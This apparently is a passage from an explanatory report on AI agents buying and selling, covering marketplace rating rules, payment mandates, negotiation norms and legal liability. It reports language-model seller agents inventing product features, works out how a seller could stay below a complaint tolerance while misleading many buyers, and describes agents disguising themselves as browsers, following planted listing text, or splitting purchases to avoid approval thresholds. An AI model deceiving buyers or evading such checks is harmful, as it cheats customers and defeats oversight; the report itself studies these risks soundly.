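fall in rating = c × (1 + λ × rating) × (complaint rate − tolerance)

where the rating runs from 0 to 1 and c sets the overall severity. The tolerance was about 7.5%, somewhat above the rate at which honest sellers attract complaints. A platform can estimate that rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as enough sellers are nearly honest. λ was about 3.6, so the same excess of complaints cost a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much as a seller with a rating of zero. The reason for the difference is that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each lie by a trusted seller produces fewer complaints.

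Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers and half of misled buyers complain. An honest seller then has a complaint rate of 5% and is not penalized. A seller that misleads a fifth of its buyers has a rate of 14% (half of 20%, plus 5% of 80%), so its rating falls and it sells less.

In the experiments, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a penalty proportional to all complaints and 96% under each of three established rating rules. The new rule also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with each of the four language models tested.

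It did less to change what the agents wrote. The penalty alone hardly reduced the number of invented features. The agents cut back only when software also responded to a fall in their rating by adding an instruction to their prompts to reverse whatever they had just changed. In the version where the instruction stayed in the prompt, invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points with two open models, and by 17 and 34 points with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

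Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest rather than obedience, because agents whose ratings never fell didn't get the note and kept inventing features. But the note is itself an instruction, and its wording probably explains much of the effect, since agents that saw it in every round became honest even where lying carried no penalty. In a real market, the seller's owner controls the prompt, and an owner who profits from invented features has little reason to add such a note. The marketplace would then have to rely on the penalty to reduce dishonest sellers' sales.

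The study also found that agents under competitive pressure invented 63% to 80% of the features they added, even when instructed to be honest. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some prompts contradicted that instruction. One version told agents that their "ONLY objective" was to beat competitors, and another told them to "ignore generic disclaimers". Agents given conflicting instructions mostly followed the one about sales.

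A seller could avoid the penalty by keeping its complaints just below the tolerance. Language models told to try this invented too much and lost their ratings. With the complaint rates above, a seller that calculated better could mislead 5.6% of its buyers without penalty. If a top-rated seller's misled buyers complain 4.6 times less often, at a rate of about 11%, it could mislead 43% of its buyers before complaints passed 7.5%. The harsher multiplier doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to complaints above the tolerance.

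Rivals could also abuse the rule by filing fake complaints. Three per hundred sales would raise an honest seller's complaint rate from 5% to 8%. Accepting complaints only from verified buyers would make this attack more expensive. The study didn't test such sabotage, groups of colluding sellers or a live market.

### Proving who sent an agent and what it may spend

When people shop online, the shop and the bank treat a click on "buy" as evidence that the customer wants the purchase. A click by an agent is weaker evidence, so payment companies have developed *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what a customer permits. These make it harder to profit from impersonating a customer, spending more than the customer allowed, changing an order after approval or falsely denying a purchase.

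Google published one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Suppose a customer wants a monitor for at most $80 and will be asleep when the sale starts. In outline, the purchase goes like this:

1. The customer reviews the instructions on a phone and signs them. This *intent mandate* describes the goods, the conditions of the purchase and when the permission expires.
2. The agent contacts a shop and identifies the company that runs it. It can do so with signed web requests, as in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol of October 2025.
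3. The shop offers a monitor for $75 and signs the offer, which commits it to that item and price.
4. The shop compares the order with the mandate. If it is unsure that they match, it can insist that the customer confirm.
5. A separate *payment mandate* tells the card network and the bank that an agent is buying and that the customer is absent. The bank approves or refuses the payment.
6. The parties keep the signed records in case of a dispute.

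A customer who is awake signs the finished order instead, which leaves less room for misunderstanding.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends similar checks for any organisation that agents contact. The organisation first verifies the operator's signature, then checks that the customer's permission covers this exact action and is still valid. It also applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation. The customer gets a receipt and a way to challenge the result.

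Checks like these can partly substitute for law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Riedl, 2025) argues that ordinary software design can handle several of the problems that agency law addresses, arguably more strictly than the law disciplines a human agent. For instance, a payment server that rejects every purchase above $80 prevents losses from larger purchases, whereas a court can only order compensation afterwards.

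A mandate proves that the agent had authority to buy, but not that the deal is fair. The $75 monitor passes every check even if another shop sells it for $55, or if text planted in the listing steered the agent away from that shop. A mandate can even weaken the customer's position if it lets the shop read the $80 limit. The customer could avoid this by signing a lower limit, or the system could show the limit only to the bank.

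No single standard had won by late 2026. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) describes the competing standards as layers that merchants will have to combine, and predicts that there will probably be no overall winner. According to Loosemore, agents had begun to make payments on their own by August, but only "at the margins".

The easiest way for an agent to avoid an identity check is to not disclose that it is an agent. Some agents run in the cloud and sign their requests, but others work inside the customer's browser, where they may look to a shop like an ordinary logged-in customer. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as a normal browser. A shop that can't detect agents can still limit large or irreversible actions for all users.

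### What norms a negotiating agent might follow

An agent's authority doesn't settle how it should behave in a negotiation. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The report, summarised in Colliander (2026), *AI ska förhandla din lön*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic declined to comment and hasn't published any resulting rules.

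Another idea that Anthropic explored would reduce how often an agent needs to consult its user. The user would sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. But no document covers everything. If an agent sent to buy a used car learns that the car has been in a collision, it should ask the user, because its price limit no longer reflects what the user would want. It needn't ask about a $50 concession within its price limit if nothing like this has come up.

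Anthropic is also considering how far an agent should trust other agents, so that it is sceptical without becoming "paranoid". An agent will overpay if it believes every claim about a rival offer, but it will miss good deals with honest sellers if it believes nothing. A sensible rule would depend on what the other agent says. The buyer's agent can ask for proof of a car's service history, give little weight to a claimed minimum price, and refuse to treat any message from the seller as an instruction.

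The hardest question is how to balance loyalty to the client with fairness to the other side. Human lawyers are a better model for loyalty than for fairness. American professional rules forbid them to make false statements of material fact to others, but don't generally require them to get the other side a fair price. A lawyer who helps a client buy a house for $20,000 less than the seller might have got has done the job well. If Anthropic wants agents to care about the outcome for both sides, it is asking more of them than lawyers usually owe the other side.

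Project Swap gives some idea of how much users would lose from this. Colliander reports that Anthropic told half of the agents for 201 employees to be ruthless and the other half to also help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus raised the score by six times as much. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their owners had ranked lower so that every agent could get one. Users might lose more in a sale where every dollar conceded goes to the other side.

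Norms of this kind would make it harder to profit from deception and from pressure on weaker negotiators, but they only bind agents whose developers adopt them. A user who wants a ruthless agent can choose another company's model, and a developer whose agents concede more than its rivals' may lose customers. The report on Project Swap also mentions the rules for American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. It suggests that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their client. If a regulator required this of every developer, none would lose customers by complying.

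### When an agent's deal binds its principal

In law, an "agent" is a person who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control, so software doesn't qualify. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who wrote the standard modern summary of American agency law. DeMott describes an AI agent as a tool that a developer creates and a user deploys. If so, a deal the tool makes is the user's own.

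American statutes have long reached nearly the same result. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

These rules settle most cases in which an agent ignores its instructions. Suppose a car owner tells her agent never to accept less than $12,000, and it agrees to $11,500. The buyer couldn't have known her limit, so the sale probably stands. It would probably stand with a human representative too, under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, which protects outsiders who reasonably rely on what the principal has led them to believe. The owner could then claim the $500 from the representative. Software has no assets, so she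 would have to claim from the company that supplied it, whose terms of service may exclude such losses.

The law has more difficulty with mistaken prices. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, and the seller sued. Under the law of mistake, a party that knew the other was making an error can't enforce the deal. Both sides had traded through programs, which can't know anything in the legal sense, so Singapore's highest court examined what the seller's programmer had known when he wrote the program. He hadn't anticipated this error or tried to exploit it, so the court ruled for the seller.

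That approach suits fixed rules better than language models. Nobody writes down in advance what a language model will offer, so its developer's knowledge is weak evidence about a particular sale. A United Nations model law on automated contracting, adopted in 2024, includes an optional rule that fits better. A party can't rely on an action by the other side's automated system if the other side could not reasonably have expected that action and the party knew or should have known this. Under this rule, a buyer whose agent got a $14,000 car for $14 would probably have to return it.

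### Who answers for an agent's lies

In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, decided in 2024, the airline's chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and awarded the customer about C$812 for negligent misrepresentation, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is consistent with DeMott's view of agents as tools.

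California has barred the airline's argument by statute since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Fraud is harder to prove than negligence because it depends on what somebody knew. Suppose an agent says that a car has never been in a collision, but its files contain a repair bill that shows otherwise, which the owner has forgotten. Agency law would treat the owner as knowing whatever her agent knew, so she might be liable for fraud. DeMott thinks that extending this rule to AI agents could simplify lawsuits. Mik urges caution because the rule concerns knowledge in human minds, and it is hard to establish what a neural network "knows". This is less of a problem when the agent can be shown to have opened the document.

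Consumer law avoids much of this difficulty. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine firms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, and it has issued guidance on agents, as TLT's *Agentic AI* explains. These rules cover traders but not a private person selling a car.

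The developer's position is less settled. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly include software, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a bad bargain alone.

Losses can also fall on the customer. US law limits what a bank customer loses through unauthorised electronic transfers, often to $50 if the customer reports a stolen card quickly, but the limit doesn't cover transfers by a person the customer gave access to. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens now say customers are liable for what agents do with their accounts. Customers could argue that software isn't a "person", but they would have to do so in court.

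### Does the law need a new framework?

In its report on Project Deal, Anthropic wrote that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, an article for the legal profession, raises questions such as whether owners authorised each deal when a brief interview gave their agents a general mandate, and who pays if a deal goes wrong because an agent invented a detail or followed a planted instruction. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

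The DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, published a paper on agents in March 2026. dig.watch's *The future of agentic AI* concludes from it that one agent can fall under data protection, competition, financial and online safety rules at once, and that regulation by sector leaves gaps. In October, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) set out how existing laws apply to personal agents. In November, the regulators sent ministers a letter about what they expect from firms that sell these agents (DRCF, 2026).

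Anthropic's statement is too strong. Statutes on electronic contracts are more than 25 years old, and contract law can determine whether the purchase of a second snowboard is binding. DeMott also warns that borrowing agency law selectively could separate its terms from the rules that give them meaning. Mik writes that apparent authority is especially hard to apply between two AI agents, because it depends on what the other party reasonably believes.

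The case for new rules is stronger on how users and developers should share losses, and on enforcement. Suppose a seller's agent cheats 10,000 buyers out of $30 each. If one buyer in a hundred sues and gets the money back, the seller pays $3,000 and keeps $297,000. A regulator or a class action can combine the claims, but first somebody has to notice the pattern. Signed records of negotiations would help people notice it, but existing law doesn't generally require agents to keep them.

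### Approving each deal or changing the market's rules

A person who approves every deal can stop mistakes that no law would undo. *The Automated but Risky Game* found that models negotiating for consumers sometimes overspent or made unreasonable deals. In Project Deal, nobody approved purchases, and Anthropic says that real agents should not work this way. By contrast, Anthropic's browser agent asks before purchases by default (Willison, 2025), and a newer agent requires approval before certain actions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions*, 2026).

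Approval takes the user's time and attention. If checking a purchase takes two minutes and the user values an hour at $30, each check uses $1 of their time. That is worthwhile for $20 purchases if more than one in twenty would otherwise be a complete waste. The $1 is negligible for a $14,000 car but far exceeds the price of a one-cent web page. Waiting for approval can also lose the deal when prices move quickly.

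Users' attention is the harder limit. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. The company's coding tool can instead show its whole plan for approval before it starts. A shopper could similarly approve one list of acceptable monitors and prices instead of each offer. Willison doubts that ordinary users can judge the security risks, however carefully the software asks for approval.

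Users who are asked to approve a purchase see only what the agent shows them. Someone asked to approve a $75 monitor can notice that they already own one, but not that the agent ignored a $55 offer or that all the sellers are colluding. An agent could also avoid an approval threshold by splitting a large purchase into smaller ones, unless the threshold applies to the total.

Rules built into the market protect people who never check anything. They have costs of their own, and each leaves a way round.

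| Market rule | Conduct it makes less profitable | Main cost | Possible way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers stake a deposit on each claim | Lying about goods | Ties up honest sellers' money | Make claims that buyers can't check |
| New identities cost money | Restarting after fraud, false-name bidding | Keeps out small newcomers | Take over an established account |
| Buyers' agents compare offers at a fixed time | Racing to answer first | Delay, and offers that go stale | Enter several offers under different names |
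| Listings use fixed fields | Sales talk and planted instructions | Loses details that don't fit | Enter false data |

The evidence for these rules comes mostly from simulations. The rules also need an operator with the power and a reason to impose them. A marketplace that earns commission on every sale gains little by slowing purchases down. Two firms whose agents negotiate by email have no operator, so they have to agree by contract on rules such as how long an offer stays open and which sums require a human signature.
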